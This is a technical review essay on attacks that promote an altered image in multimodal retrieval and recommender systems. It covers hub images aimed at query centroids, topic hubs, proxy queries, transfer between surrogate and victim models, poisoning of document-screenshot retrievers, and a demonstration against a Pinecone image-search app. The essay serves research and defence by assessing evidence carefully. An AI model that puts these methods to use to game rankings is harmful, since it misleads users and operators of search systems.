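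Even the hub made from bird descriptions still ranked first for about 1,200 captions, roughly 12 times as many as the most frequent natural hub. Zhang and colleagues think video captions work best because they mention everyday objects and scenes, as MS COCO captions do. The attacker needs text that resembles the users' queries in subject and style, but doesn't need the queries themselves.

The paper uses MS COCO captions as a substitute for queries and never tests on a log of real searches, so it is harder to say how well this would work on a real search engine. The captions describe a photograph in a sentence, while a shopper may type two words and a brand name.

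### Hubs for one topic

A seller of kettles gains nothing from appearing in searches for dogs, and an image that appears in every search attracts attention. The tool in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, for example, looks for items that come up for unusually many queries. Zhang and colleagues therefore also made concept-specific hubs, which are supposed to rank high for queries on one topic but not for others. The method is the same, except that the sample contains only queries on that topic.

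They defined topics in two ways. For word hubs, they had ChatGPT pick 100 words for visible things from the MS COCO captions, and the sample for each word was every caption that contained it. For cluster hubs, they used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, to divide the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters, averaging 25 captions each. A cluster can include captions that share no words, such as one about mountain climbing and one about camping.

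| Type of hub | Top-1, target captions | Top-10, target captions | Top-1, unrelated captions | Top-10, unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster | 100.0% | 100.0% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Cluster hubs do better because their target captions were chosen to be close together. Captions that share a word can be far apart, since "car" may appear in a caption about a street, a dog or a wedding. The starting images were random photographs, so the hubs' success didn't come from images that already showed the topic.

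Word hubs almost never ranked high for captions outside their topic, but cluster hubs ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated captions (more than 2,000). Their median rank for unrelated captions was 24 in a gallery of 5,000. A seller might not mind the extra exposure, but it makes the image easier to notice.

These figures provide little evidence about unseen queries. The sample for a word is every caption containing it, and the test uses those same captions. The paper doesn't describe holding back any captions to test the clusters either. The 100% rate shows that one image can rank first for about 25 similar queries that the attacker knows, which supports the earlier guess that similar target queries are much easier than random ones.

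#### Topics defined with proxy queries

The proxy versions of these tests do separate the attacker's queries from the users' queries. For a word hub, the attacker averages the proxy captions that contain a word, and the test uses the MS COCO captions that contain the same word. For a cluster hub, Zhang and colleagues pool the proxy and MS COCO captions and divide the pool into 300 clusters. They average only the proxy captions in a cluster and test the hub on the MS COCO captions in the same cluster.

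| Source of the proxy queries | Word hubs, top-1 | Cluster hubs, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| AudioCaps | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200 | 18.2% | 71.6% |

Word hubs made with proxy captions from MSR-VTT reached 67.1%, against 28.6% for those made with the real captions. The difference probably comes from the choice of words, since knowing less about the queries is unlikely to help an attacker. The test with real captions used 100 words chosen because they name distinctive things, while the proxy test used words that appear in both datasets, some of which may be easier targets. The results also vary widely between words, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The paper doesn't report how often these hubs rank high for unrelated captions, so some may be close to general hubs.

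The cluster test gives the attacker more help. It clusters the real queries together with the proxies, so the proxy and real captions in each cluster are already known to be close to each other. An actual attacker could cluster only the proxies. Some of those clusters would have no real queries nearby, and the attacker couldn't tell which. The test also leaves out real queries in clusters without proxies, which are the queries that the proxies represent worst.

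This selection may explain why AudioCaps does better than MSR-VTT here after doing much worse with general hubs. If two datasets overlap in only a few places, the test measures only those places. The CUB-200 result has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests it comes from a single mixed cluster.

The real captions give only limited help, because they affect which proxies are averaged but aren't averaged themselves. A rate of 96.7% therefore means that the hub usually ranks first for real queries in the same small region as the attacker's proxies. It doesn't measure how many real queries on a topic lie in such a region. A fairer test would cluster the proxies alone, fix the boundaries, and then assign the real queries to clusters. The word test is closer to this, since a seller can choose the word "toaster" without seeing anyone's searches.

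An attacker who can insert several images could cover several regions. Ben-Tov and Sharif show that finding the best set of passages is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. They instead use k-means to split the sample queries into as many groups as there are passages, then aim each passage at the centroid of one group.

### Unknown users instead of unknown queries

A similar problem arises in recommender systems, which shops use to choose products to show a customer who hasn't searched for anything. The system represents each user as a vector based on past purchases or clicks, and ranks products by how well their vectors match the user's. The user's vector takes the place of the query, and the attacker wants a product to rank high for users whose vectors are unknown.

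In *Adversarial Item Promotion*, Liu and Larson (2021) attacked three recommenders that use product photos to rank new items. A new item has no sales history, so its photo counts for more. AlexRank compares a product's photo with photos of the user's earlier choices. VBPR adds a score for the photo to a score based on purchase patterns. DVBPR trains its own image network on the shop's data and multiplies the photo's vector by the user's.

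Their insider attack, INSA, assumes access to the vectors of all users. It changes the photo to raise the sum of the predicted scores. For VBPR, the visual part of this sum is

Σ_u θ_u · E f(c + r)

where θ_u is the vector of user u and E is a matrix that converts the photo's features into the same space. The sum equals the number of users times the score for the average user, so INSA aims at a centroid just as the hub attack does. For DVBPR, the attack sums the exponentials of the scores instead. This gives the most weight to users who already score the item highly, the opposite of the hinge loss.

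The expert attack, EXPA, uses no user vectors. The attacker picks a product that sells well, called the hook, and moves the new photo's vector towards the hook's, using the same loss that Bai and colleagues used to move a pedestrian photo towards a probe. The attacker hopes the new photo will then reach many users for the same reasons the hook does.

Liu and Larson tested both attacks on men's clothing from Amazon and on Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site, with about 34,000 users each. For each user, the recommender ranked 1,002 items: 1,000 that another system had judged relevant, one test item and one new item. The budget was 32/255, twice that of the hub experiments. The table shows how often a new item reached a user's top five, averaged over 1,000 new items.

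| Shop and recommender | Unaltered | INSA | EXPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank | 0.11% | 82.96% | 0.36% |
| Amazon, VBPR | 0.17% | 26.78% | 1.50% |
| Amazon, DVBPR | 0.10% | 72.11% | 6.46% |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.03% | 93.99% | 0.02% |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.22% | 7.83% | 0.48% |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.11% | 27.11% | 3.84% |

An item placed at random among 1,002 would reach the top five for 0.5% of users. Unaltered new items do worse than that because the other items on the list were chosen for their relevance to the user. EXPA exceeds the random rate in only three of the six cases.

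EXPA's best result, 6.46%, still amounts to about 2,200 users instead of 34, which could matter to a seller. But its two best results are against DVBPR, whose image network an outsider could not simply download. Liu and Larson defend the assumption that an attacker using EXPA knows the image model by noting that many shops use public ones, but this defence doesn't apply to DVBPR.

INSA and EXPA differ much as the centroid and the medoid do. INSA aims at an average over all users, while EXPA aims at one real item, the hook, so its result depends on that item's peculiarities. The hook was the item with the most interactions in each dataset, a pair of Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy. Despite its popularity, the coat seldom reached users' top five in these recommenders, so a photo close to it couldn't rise far either. An item may sell well because of its price or brand,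 neither of which is visible in its photo.

INSA is best read as an upper limit, and Liu and Larson call its assumptions unrealistic. They gave it every user's vector, so their results don't show what an attacker could do with a sample of 100 users.

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* describes an attack with fewer requirements. To target one person, the attacker opens an account, copies that person's purchase history, and optimises the photo for that account. To target a group with similar tastes, or all users, the attacker invents a single customer to represent them. This invented customer serves the same purpose as a proxy query.

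### Learning from a tenth of the users

*AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who sees the histories of 10% of users and knows neither the recommender nor its image model. The attack learns user vectors from these histories and from the photos of the items in them. A small network turns the vectors into a change to the product photo. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then redraws the photo with that change. The loss penalises visible differences from the original, but there is no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

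The gains were small. Against VBPR on the Amazon data, the ten least popular items reached the top five for 2.05% of users on average, compared with 0.12% for INSA and 0.02% for EXPA in the same black-box test. Against DVBPR, they did so for only 0.11% of users.

Ling and colleagues credit the improvement to the real users' preferences, but their results leave room for doubt. In another test, the attacker trained on data from the other shop's users instead of the target shop's. The rate on Amazon was then 1.88%, almost as high as with a tenth of Amazon's users. On Tradesy, it was 0.35% in both cases. Taste in clothes may be similar across the two shops, so that one shop's user histories are a good substitute for the other's.

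The other reading is that the user histories matter less than the diffusion model's redrawing of the photo. When Ling and colleagues removed the change based on user vectors but still passed the photo through the diffusion model, the average rate was 0.82%. That is 40% of the full effect and about seven times the rate for INSA, although it varied considerably between runs.

Recommenders that also use the product description are harder to influence through the photo. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested INSA and EXPA on a system that combines text and images in a language model. On Amazon clothing, INSA put the target item in the top 20 for 8.7% of users and EXPA for 12.5%, but each put it in the top five for less than 1%. Their explanation is that the unaltered description keeps the item's combined vector from moving far.

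Their own attack changes the photo and the description together, and it put the item in the top 20 for 71.7% of users. It aims at the centroid of many popular items in the same category instead of EXPA's single hook, and an outsider can find those items on a public bestseller list. However, it is a poisoning attack, which plants altered items in the histories of accounts the attacker controls. Planting those histories without changing any photo or text put the item in the top 20 for 26.7% of users, so the 71.7% doesn't show how well aiming at the centroid would work for a seller who can only upload a picture.

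## Why are text queries easier to capture than image queries?

The hub ranked first for 85.1% of captions, but when Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on ImageBind with bird photos as queries, it ranked first for only 5.5% of them. It still ranked in the top 10 for 87.7% of the photos, which looks close to the 99.0% for captions.

But chance alone gives 5% in the bird gallery of 200 photos (one per species) and only 0.2% in the caption test's gallery of 5,000. The hub therefore did about 18 times better than chance for photo queries and about 500 times better for caption queries. Its median rank for bird queries was 4.2, so about three of the 200 stored photos usually ranked above it. In a gallery of 5,000 similar photos, about 80 would rank above it.

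The other models show the same weakness at first place.

| Embedding model | Right species first, no hub | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 59.2% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 59.5% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 12.1% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

In the two models that search best, the hub ranked first least often but reached the top ten most often. Probably a few photos of the right species and its lookalikes are very close to each query in these models, and the hub ranks above nearly everything else. On OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub came first only 1.9 times as often as the most frequent natural hub, compared with 207 times as often for captions on ImageBind.

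Search quality can't explain the difference between text and image queries. OpenCLIP-RN50 is about equally poor at both tasks, ranking the right image first for 28.3% of captions and 22.0% of bird photos. Yet its hub ranked first for 97.6% of captions and only 20.0% of photos. The photo test also used a smaller gallery, which should have made it easier for the attacker.

### Two regions in one space

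Zhang and colleagues point instead to the modality gap, meaning that images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space in a model such as CLIP. Researchers usually measure the gap by scaling every vector to length one, then taking the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports 0.82 for CLIP on MS COCO. The gap persists in newer models. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), which uses reconstructed vectors and another dataset, reports 0.72 for CLIP and 1.08 for the more recent SigLIP2.

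The gap between images and texts persists even though training pulls each image towards its caption. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the start of training, when the images form one tight cluster and the texts another, far away. The training loss is low as soon as each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images, even if it is still far from all of them. The gradient then almost vanishes, so the two clusters stay apart.

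This gap does no harm to ordinary search, because the order of the results is unchanged if every stored image is farther from the caption by the same amount. The gap matters only if one image can be moved across it while the others stay where they are.

### The arithmetic

The paper gives these average cosine similarities for ImageBind:

| Pair | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An image and texts in general | 0.014 |
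| A text and other texts | 0.219 |
| An image and other images | 0.292 |
| An image and its own captions | 0.311 |
| The hub and captions in general | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and the captions | 0.454 |

The hub's cosine with the centre of the captions is 0.86, an angle of about 30 degrees. For an ordinary image the cosine is only 0.03, or about 88 degrees. The perturbation has moved the image out of the image region and most of the way to the centre of the captions.

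For text queries, the hub, unlike real images, is close to whatever all captions have in common. A correct image resembles its caption only in content, while the hub scores higher on average without matching the content at all.

An image query is on the same side of the gap between image and text embeddings as every stored image, and even two unrelated images have a similarity of 0.292. The hub's best position is therefore the centre of the images. Its highest possible average similarity to them is the length of the mean image vector, about √0.292, or 0.54.

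The real match also gets the 0.292, plus whatever its shared content with the query adds. Zhang and colleagues don't report the match's similarity, but their other averages support a rough guess. On average, an image is 0.297 more similar to its own caption than to a random text. If two photos of the same thing share at least that much, the match has a similarity of about 0.59, which is more than even a perfectly placed hub would have. A hub only as close to the centre as the caption hub would reach about 0.47.

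This estimate is rough because it assumes that the shared part and the content are independent, and because the paper doesn't specify which images the averages come from. Bird photos are presumably more alike than photos in general, which would raise both the highest similarity the hub can reach and the similarity of the match.

The paper also suggests that hubs are less effective against vectors of a single modality because those vectors are more compact. Compactness alone should make hubs more effective, as it tended to among Ben-Tov and Sharif's text models. If the estimate above is right, image queries are harder to capture because their true matches are even closer to them than a hub is.

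### Why averages are not enough

Zhang and colleagues offer the modality gap as a conjecture, and the average similarities can't prove it. Suppose the hub had a similarity of 0.392 to every caption, while half the correct images had a similarity of 0.20 to their captions and half had 0.422. The correct images would still average 0.311, but the hub would beat only half of them. To rank first, the hub also has to beat the wrong images, and a wrong image already ranks first for 51.6% of captions when there is no hub.

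In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) found that averages are misleading in a related task, where CLIP labels an image with the class whose text is closest. As they gradually shifted the image and text vectors towards each other, the gap shrank steadily, but accuracy rose only a little before it fell. The shift adds a bonus to each class's score that is larger for some classes than for others. At full strength, the classes with the largest bonuses tended to receive the most predictions (an average rank correlation of 0.74 over ten datasets), so closing the gap carelessly can itself produce hubs.

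### Document search with little visible gap

If the conjecture is right, text queries should also be hard to capture on a model without a gap. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attacked engines that store document pages as screenshots and search them by text. They tried to make one altered page rank first for every query. It ranked first for nearly all unseen queries on CLIP, but for none on ColPali or GME, two newer models designed for such searches.

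They also plotted 100 queries and their pages in two dimensions. CLIP's texts and images formed separate clusters, while ColPali's and GME's were mixed together. They suggest that CLIP's queries all lie in one area that a single image can approach, and that the other two models have no such area.

The result is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't establish it. A two-dimensional plot distorts distances, and the paper doesn't measure the gap itself. ColPali and GME are also five to eight times larger than the CLIP model, and they put the right page first for 67% and 58% of queries, against 21% for CLIP, so the altered page had stronger competition. The attack also had to make a language model give a set reply after reading the page, which may have lowered the page's rank.

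### Late interaction as a rival explanation

ColPali also compares queries and pages in an unusual way, called late interaction. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the steps. The model divides a page into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and computes a vector for each, so a page has 1,024 vectors instead of one. The query has one vector per token, a word or part of a word. Each token finds the patch most similar to it, and the page's score is the sum of these best similarities:

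S(q, c) = Σ_i max_j ⟨q_i, c_j⟩

Here q_i is the vector of token i and c_j is the vector of patch j. Using separate vectors could make a general hub harder to build, because the page has no single vector to move to the centre of the queries. The altered page needs a patch that closely matches each word users might type, and a page that really contains those words already has such patches.

Late interaction can't explain why GME resists, since GME computes one vector per page. To see how much late interaction contributes to ColPali's resistance, Shereen and colleagues replaced the scoring rule and repeated the attack. With the normal rule, the altered page never ranked first. When the score used the average over patches instead of the maximum, the page ranked first for 25% of queries. A softened maximum gave 15% or 5%, depending on whether the model received a text prompt with the page. Averaging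 the query's vectors and the page's vectors, then taking the cosine between the two averages, gave 5%. Shereen and colleagues conclude that the scoring rule accounts for only part of the resistance.

The test set had only 20 queries, so these rates correspond to five, three and one successes. The 5% for the cosine of the averages is therefore hardly different from zero. It is also the more informative result, because that rule turns ColPali into an ordinary one-vector engine, and the attack still failed on the other 19 queries.

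The 25% may have little to do with late interaction. Averaging over patches gives the same score as taking the dot product of the query's summed token vectors and the page's mean patch vector. For a given query, this ranks pages as the cosine rule does, except that the length of the mean vector also affects the score. The mean is long when all the patches point the same way, but the patches on a page of varied text point in many directions. An attacker could therefore raise a page's rank by making its patches alike, without turning its mean vector closer to the queries.

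A larger experiment suggests that late interaction is weak protection. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) added one altered page to 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots. They set no limit on the pixel changes, optimised the page on about 30,000 queries and tested it on 3,610 others. The page ranked first for 10.3% of the test queries on ColPali, which uses late interaction, and 11.8% on DSE, which computes one vector per page. The difference was larger in the top ten, which the page reached for 26.4% of test queries on ColPali and 41.9% on DSE.

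For small groups of known, similar queries, ColPali was easier to attack than DSE, requiring smaller changes to the image. One possible reason is that an attacker can use different patches for different words, which helps when the words are few and known.

These results also suggest that GME's resistance may not be absolute. DSE was clearly vulnerable, and it starts from the same 2-billion-parameter model as GME, Qwen2-VL. Shereen and colleagues optimised on only 80 queries and let each pixel value change by at most 8/255, so a stronger attack on GME might have succeeded more often. Among alternatives to the modality gap as an explanation for their results, I find search quality more plausible than late interaction.

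### What closing the gap should do to a hub

A more direct test would change only the gap, and Chowers and colleagues describe a suitable method. They prove that shifting all the stored items across the gap doesn't change any ranking if the gap is perpendicular to the directions in which those items differ, because each item's squared distance to a given query changes by the same amount. They also prove that the shift makes the rankings more robust to random noise in the stored vectors.

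Neither proof covers a hub. The first applies only to items on their own side of the gap, and the hub has already moved off the images' side. The noise in the second averages zero, whereas an attacker pushes in a chosen direction. A shift that brings the real images up to the captions would carry the hub past the captions, so a hub made for the original model should become less effective. An attacker who knew about the shift could adjust the hub to account for it.

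The method in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) should be harder to get around. It subtracts the average image vector from every image and the average text vector from every text, which improved CLIP's results on galleries that mix the two. After the subtraction, the captions' vectors average to zero, so any image's average dot product with them is also zero. This leaves no general centre for an attacker to move an image towards, though captions on a single topic would still have a centre of their own.

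There is some evidence from natural hubs. *TowerBridge* (2026) edited the weights of 21 CLIP models to narrow the gap, which reduced hubness in all of them. Across the models, the median share of failed MS COCO text searches that returned one of the original model's hubs fell from 28.1% to 18.7%. But the edits also widened the margin between right and wrong images, so the smaller gap may not be the cause. An attacker, unlike a natural hub, can also adapt to a change in the model.

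*Cross the Gap* describes two models that would suit an experiment with adversarial hubs. Both were fine-tuned from the same CLIP model but at different temperatures, a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates matching from non-matching pairs. One has a gap of 0.88 and the other 0.007. If the conjecture is right, a hub aimed at text queries should do much worse on the model with the smaller gap, provided the two models are about equally good at ordinary search.

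## Does the promotion survive a change of embedding model?

Most of the attacks described so far use the victim model's parameters. A seller who doesn't know which model a shop runs can instead optimise a photo on a surrogate model and upload it. The shop's engine then computes its own vector from the pixels, which may not even have the same number of entries as the surrogate's vector. The promotion therefore transfers only if the altered pixels affect both models in a similar way.

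An attacker can also use several surrogates at once, in the hope that a change that works on all of them will work on one more. Zhang and colleagues extend the centroid attack in this way. They compute the centroid m_i of the sample queries separately in each surrogate f_i, then use PGD to find one perturbation for all K surrogates:

maximise Σ_i λ_i · cos( f_i(c + r), m_i ), where no pixel value of r exceeds ε in size

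Every surrogate has the same weight, λ_i = 1/K. The finished image is then added to the gallery of a victim model that was not used in the optimisation.

### Digits that rose but stayed out of sight

Zhou and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST digits and measured how well the attack transferred between them. LeNet is an early convolutional network, C2F1 is the three-layer network from their main experiments, and ResNet-18 is the largest. They altered each digit to raise its rank for one query on one network, then checked its rank for the same query on the other two. The table gives the average rank percentile, which was 50% before the attack.

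| Optimised on | Ranked by LeNet | Ranked by C2F1 | Ranked by ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 16.6% | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| C2F1 | 28.6% | 2.1% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 24.4% | 27.0% | 2.2% |

The paper doesn't state the budget for this test, but the 2.1% for C2F1 matches its earlier result at ε = 0.3.

In a gallery of 10,000 digits, the white-box attack raised the average image from place 5,000 to about place 210 on the two stronger networks. The transferred images rose by about 1,500 places or more, ending up between places 2,440 and 3,510, but users are unlikely to scroll that far. The gallery holds only about 1,000 images of each digit, so someone who searched with a 7 would have to scroll past all the other 7s and well over a thousand wrong digits to reach one of the transferred images.

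These are averages, and an average of 27.0% could also arise if 46% of the images ranked first and the rest stayed in the middle. Zhou and colleagues report no top-k rates, so a few digits may have reached the first page, though the typical one probably did not.

The promotion results hardly support their conclusion that a larger network with a better design is harder to attack. The white-box attack succeeded as completely on ResNet-18 as on C2F1, and digits optimised on LeNet rose slightly higher on ResNet-18 than on C2F1. Their other conclusion, that ResNet-18 is the best surrogate, fits the table better. Images optimised on ResNet-18 rose higher on LeNet than those optimised on C2F1, and higher on C2F1 than those optimised on LeNet.

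Zhou and colleagues also moved altered digits between surrogate and victim C2F1 networks that had the same architecture but different parameters, and they report similar transfer. Knowing the victim's architecture was therefore much less useful than having its parameters.

### Pedestrian photos and the difference between demotion and promotion

Bai, Li and colleagues tested transfer between larger networks in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019), the fuller version of their study of pedestrian photos. They trained a ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-50 and a DenseNet-121, and let each pixel value change by at most 5/255. For each person that a user might search for, their attack perturbs all the stored photos of that person, whereas a seller inserts one image and leaves the rest alone.

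All of their transfer figures are for demotion, which pushes photos of the right person down the list and so lowers mean average precision. On the Market-1501 collection, with 19,732 test photos, the three networks scored between 77.5% and 79.1% before the attack. The white-box attack with repeated steps reduced their scores to about 0.5% or less, while perturbations made using one of the other two networks reduced them to between 24.7% and 36.0%. A random order would score roughly 0.1%, since the photos show 751 different people, so the transferred attack more than halved the scores but left them far above chance.

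Combining surrogates made the transferred attack stronger. Bai and colleagues added a fourth network, a ResNet-50 trained with a triplet loss, and attacked three of the four at a time. The score of the network left out fell to 14.6% for ResNet-50 (from 24.7% with the best single surrogate), 17.0% for ResNeXt-50 (from 25.1%) and 21.2% for DenseNet-121 (from 29.4%). HACNN, a more elaborate network that uses attention to deal with badly aligned photos, still scored 33% to 36% against these combinations, down from 75.3%.

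Between the two ResNet-50s, the shared architecture helped perturbations transfer in only one direction. Perturbations from the first left the triplet-trained one with 36% of its original score, about the same share as they left DenseNet-121 (37%) and slightly more than they left ResNeXt-50 (32%). Perturbations from the triplet-trained ResNet-50 left the other one with 50% of its score, compared with about 60% for the two networks with a different architecture. Both transfers were much weaker than the white-box attack, which left less than 1%.

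For promotion, the paper gives example rankings but no transfer rate. Its demotion figures can't be used instead, because demotion is easier. When Zhou and colleagues pushed well-ranked digits down the list, with LeNet or C2F1 as the surrogate, the transferred images fell from just over 2% of the way down the list to between 9% and 10%. This drop of about 700 places is smaller than the promoted digits' rise, but it is more than enough to remove a rival's product from the first page, whereas a seller gains nothing from a rise of 2,000 places from the middle of the list.

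Attacks that only break correct matches can transfer well even between modern models. In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), attacks on two versions of CLIP succeeded 81% and 85% of the time, even though the image-caption pairs had been altered using a different model.

### Four multimodal encoders

Zhang and colleagues ran the most relevant test of promotion. They used their general hub, the gallery of 5,000 photographs, the 25,000 captions and a budget of 16/255. Each of their four models was the victim in turn, with the other three as surrogates. An image placed at random would rank first for 0.02% of captions and have a median rank of 2,500.

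The promotion survived almost intact on ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, where the hub ranked first for 76.9% and 76.2% of captions and reached the top ten for about 98% on both. It mostly disappeared on AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, where the hub ranked first for 0.2% and 0.1% of captions, or about 50 and 25 out of 25,000. An average photograph in that gallery ranks first for five. The hub reached the top ten for 1.1% of captions on AudioCLIP and 0.7% on OpenCLIP-RN50, compared with 0.2% by chance.

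OpenCLIP-RN50 was the easiest of the four models to attack when the attacker had its parameters, with a top-1 rate of 97.6%, but the hardest when the attacker didn't. A model's white-box result therefore doesn't predict how well it will resist a transferred image.

In the two failures, the hub's median rank was 597 on AudioCLIP and 764 on OpenCLIP-RN50, too low for a shopper to notice any effect from the attack. Those ranks are still only 12% and 15% of the way down the list, whereas the transferred digits averaged between 24% and 35%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the perturbation moves the image towards the centre of the captions in the victim's space, but not close enough to outrank the other photographs.

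A perturbation meant to promote an item can even lower its rank on a different model. In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025), the attacker alters stored videos to make them rank higher for text queries. Perturbations optimised on one model, called Sing, fitted it so closely that on two other models the videos reached the top results less often than with no attack.

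### One encoder under two names

The high rates for ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT are less impressive because the two are not separate models. Zhang and colleagues say that ImageBind preserves OpenCLIP-ViT's core visual encoder and adds other kinds of input. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), who introduced the model in *ImageBind*, took already trained image and text encoders from OpenCLIP's ViT-H model and kept both frozen. They trained only the encoders for audio, depth, heat and motion. They note that ImageBind's scores on tasks with images and text therefore match OpenCLIP's.

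So an image should get practically the same vector from ImageBind as from OpenCLIP's ViT-H. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of their OpenCLIP-ViT, but its search results suggest that it is also ViT-H. With no hub in the gallery, the right photograph ranked first for 48.4% of captions on ImageBind and 48.5% on OpenCLIP-ViT, and reached the top ten for 81.0% and 81.1%. For bird photos, the right species ranked first for 59.2% of queries on ImageBind and 59.5% on OpenCLIP-ViT. Two encoders with different weights would be unlikely to score this closely on every measure.

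The 76% to 77% is therefore best read as coming from a nearly white-box attack, since the surrogates include a copy of the victim's image encoder. This reading also explains why the rates are slightly lower than the 84% to 85% of the true white-box attack, because the copy accounts for only a third of the attack's objective and the same pixels must also work on two unrelated surrogates.

Zhang and colleagues' reason for leaving out the results for single surrogates fits this less well. They say combinations worked better, but a copy of the victim's encoder alone should do at least as well as a combination that contains it. They may mean that combinations did better on average over all four victims.

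Hubs for a single topic also kept working when the model changed in name only. Zhang and colleagues made them on ImageBind alone and tested them on OpenCLIP, presumably the ViT version. Word hubs ranked first for 26.1% of their target captions, compared with 28.6% on ImageBind, and cluster hubs ranked first for 100% on both. Transfer between other pairs of models was much weaker. Targeting a small group of similar captions makes promotion far easier on a known model, but it apparently doesn't make up for building the hub on the wrong model.

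### Related models with different weights

AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50 are relatives too. An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), explains that AudioCLIP's developers started with a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it on sound and pictures. Fine-tuning changed the weights, and the two models now perform quite differently in search, with the right photograph ranking first for 28.3% of captions on OpenCLIP-RN50 and 18.8% on AudioCLIP. In the hub test, the hub failed whenever one of them was the victim, even though the other was among the surrogates.

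The earlier paper's attack transferred well between these two models. It perturbs an image, again within 16/255, so that the model assigns it a chosen label. AudioCLIP assigned the chosen label to 88% of the images made on OpenCLIP-RN50, and OpenCLIP-RN50 did so for 92% of those made on AudioCLIP. The rate was 100% in both directions between ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, but 0% or 1% between models from different pairs. Both papers used a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, so a different checkpoint probably doesn't explain why the hubs failed.

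The more likely reason is that labelling is an easier test. An image gets the chosen label if it is closer to that label than to the other labels, but to rank first in a search it has to be closer to the caption than all the other images are. The labels are all on the text side of the modality gap, so an image can be far from all of them and still be closest to the chosen one, whereas a hub has to cross most of the gap. In one attack on ImageBind in the earlier paper, the altered images had an average similarity of only 0.26 to the chosen label, compared with 0.29 between a genuine image and its label, yet the model gave 98% of them the chosen label. In a caption search, an image with a similarity of 0.26 would usually rank below the right photograph. A high transfer rate for labelling is therefore weak evidence that promotion transfers.

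*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer encoder with a very different kind of altered image. The method started from a blank white image, tried random changes to single colour values, and kept those that raised the image's similarity to a chosen target. It changed less than 1% of the values, so the result looks like white paper with a few coloured dots. On the OpenCLIP model used to make the image, the target was the closest of 1,000 class names 94.1% of the time. On DINOv3, an image-only encoder, the corresponding rate was 85.8%, with the average vector of each class as the target.

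Gupta and colleagues report that images altered by changing isolated dots transfer only weakly between CLIP and DINOv3, which belong to different model families. This result doesn't translate directly into promotion rates, because the altered image was the query and the targets were the items being ranked, whereas promotion alters a stored image. Changing isolated dots may also produce especially fragile images.

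### The Pinecone demonstration

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a working search application where users search for pictures with a picture. The application is a demonstration by Pinecone, which sells a vector database. They filled it with the same 200 bird photos as in their other image-query tests, made hubs on OpenCLIP-ViT alone with a budget of 16/255, and inserted the hubs one at a time.

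The hub ranked first for 7.5% of the queries, in the top three for 21.4% and in the top five for 31.7%. A random photo would reach those ranks for 0.5%, 1.5% and 2.5% of queries, so the hub reached them 13 to 15 times as often. In a gallery of 20,000 similar photos, though, a photo that ranked in the top five here would rank in the top 500.

Pinecone's tutorial for the application loads a public model, clip-vit-base-patch32, although Zhang and colleagues describe the victim as a proprietary variant of CLIP. Anyone who reads the tutorial can download the model and mount a white-box attack. The test is still informative because the surrogate was a different model. The victim is a smaller network, and it ranks the right species first for only 25.4% of the photos, compared with 59.5% for OpenCLIP-ViT. These differences make the test the clearest case of a promotion that partly survived a change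 of weights.

The paper gives no white-box result for Pinecone's model, so it is hard to say how much of the promotion survived. The hub's top-1 rate was higher on Pinecone's model than the 4.1% it reached on OpenCLIP-ViT with full access, but that is because Pinecone's model searches poorly, which leaves weaker matches for a hub to beat. OpenCLIP-RN50 is a better comparison because it searches about as badly, ranking the right species first for 22.0% of the photos. On that model, a white-box hub ranked first for 20.0% of queries and in the top five for 59.4%. Compared with that hub, the transferred hub kept a little over a third of the top-1 rate and about half of the top-five rate.

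Promotion may also survive a change of embedding model more easily when the queries are images rather than text. The hub starts as a bird photo among other bird photos, already on the image side of the modality gap, and only has to move towards their centre. This is a guess, because no experiment compares image and text queries on the same surrogate and victim models.

### The rates side by side

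In the table below, "no attack" is the untouched system's score for the pedestrian photos and the chance level everywhere else. Lower figures are better for the attacker in the first three rows, and higher figures are better in the rest.

| Test | Gallery size | Budget | Measure | No attack | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one surrogate | 10,000 | probably 0.3 | average rank percentile | 50% | 2.1–16.6% | 24.4–35.1% |
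| Pedestrians (demotion), one surrogate | 19,732 | 5/255 | mean average precision | 77.5–79.1% | 0.4–0.5% | 24.7–36.0% |
| Pedestrians (demotion), three surrogates | 19,732 | 5/255 | mean average precision | 77.5–79.1% | 0.4–0.5% | 14.6–21.2% |
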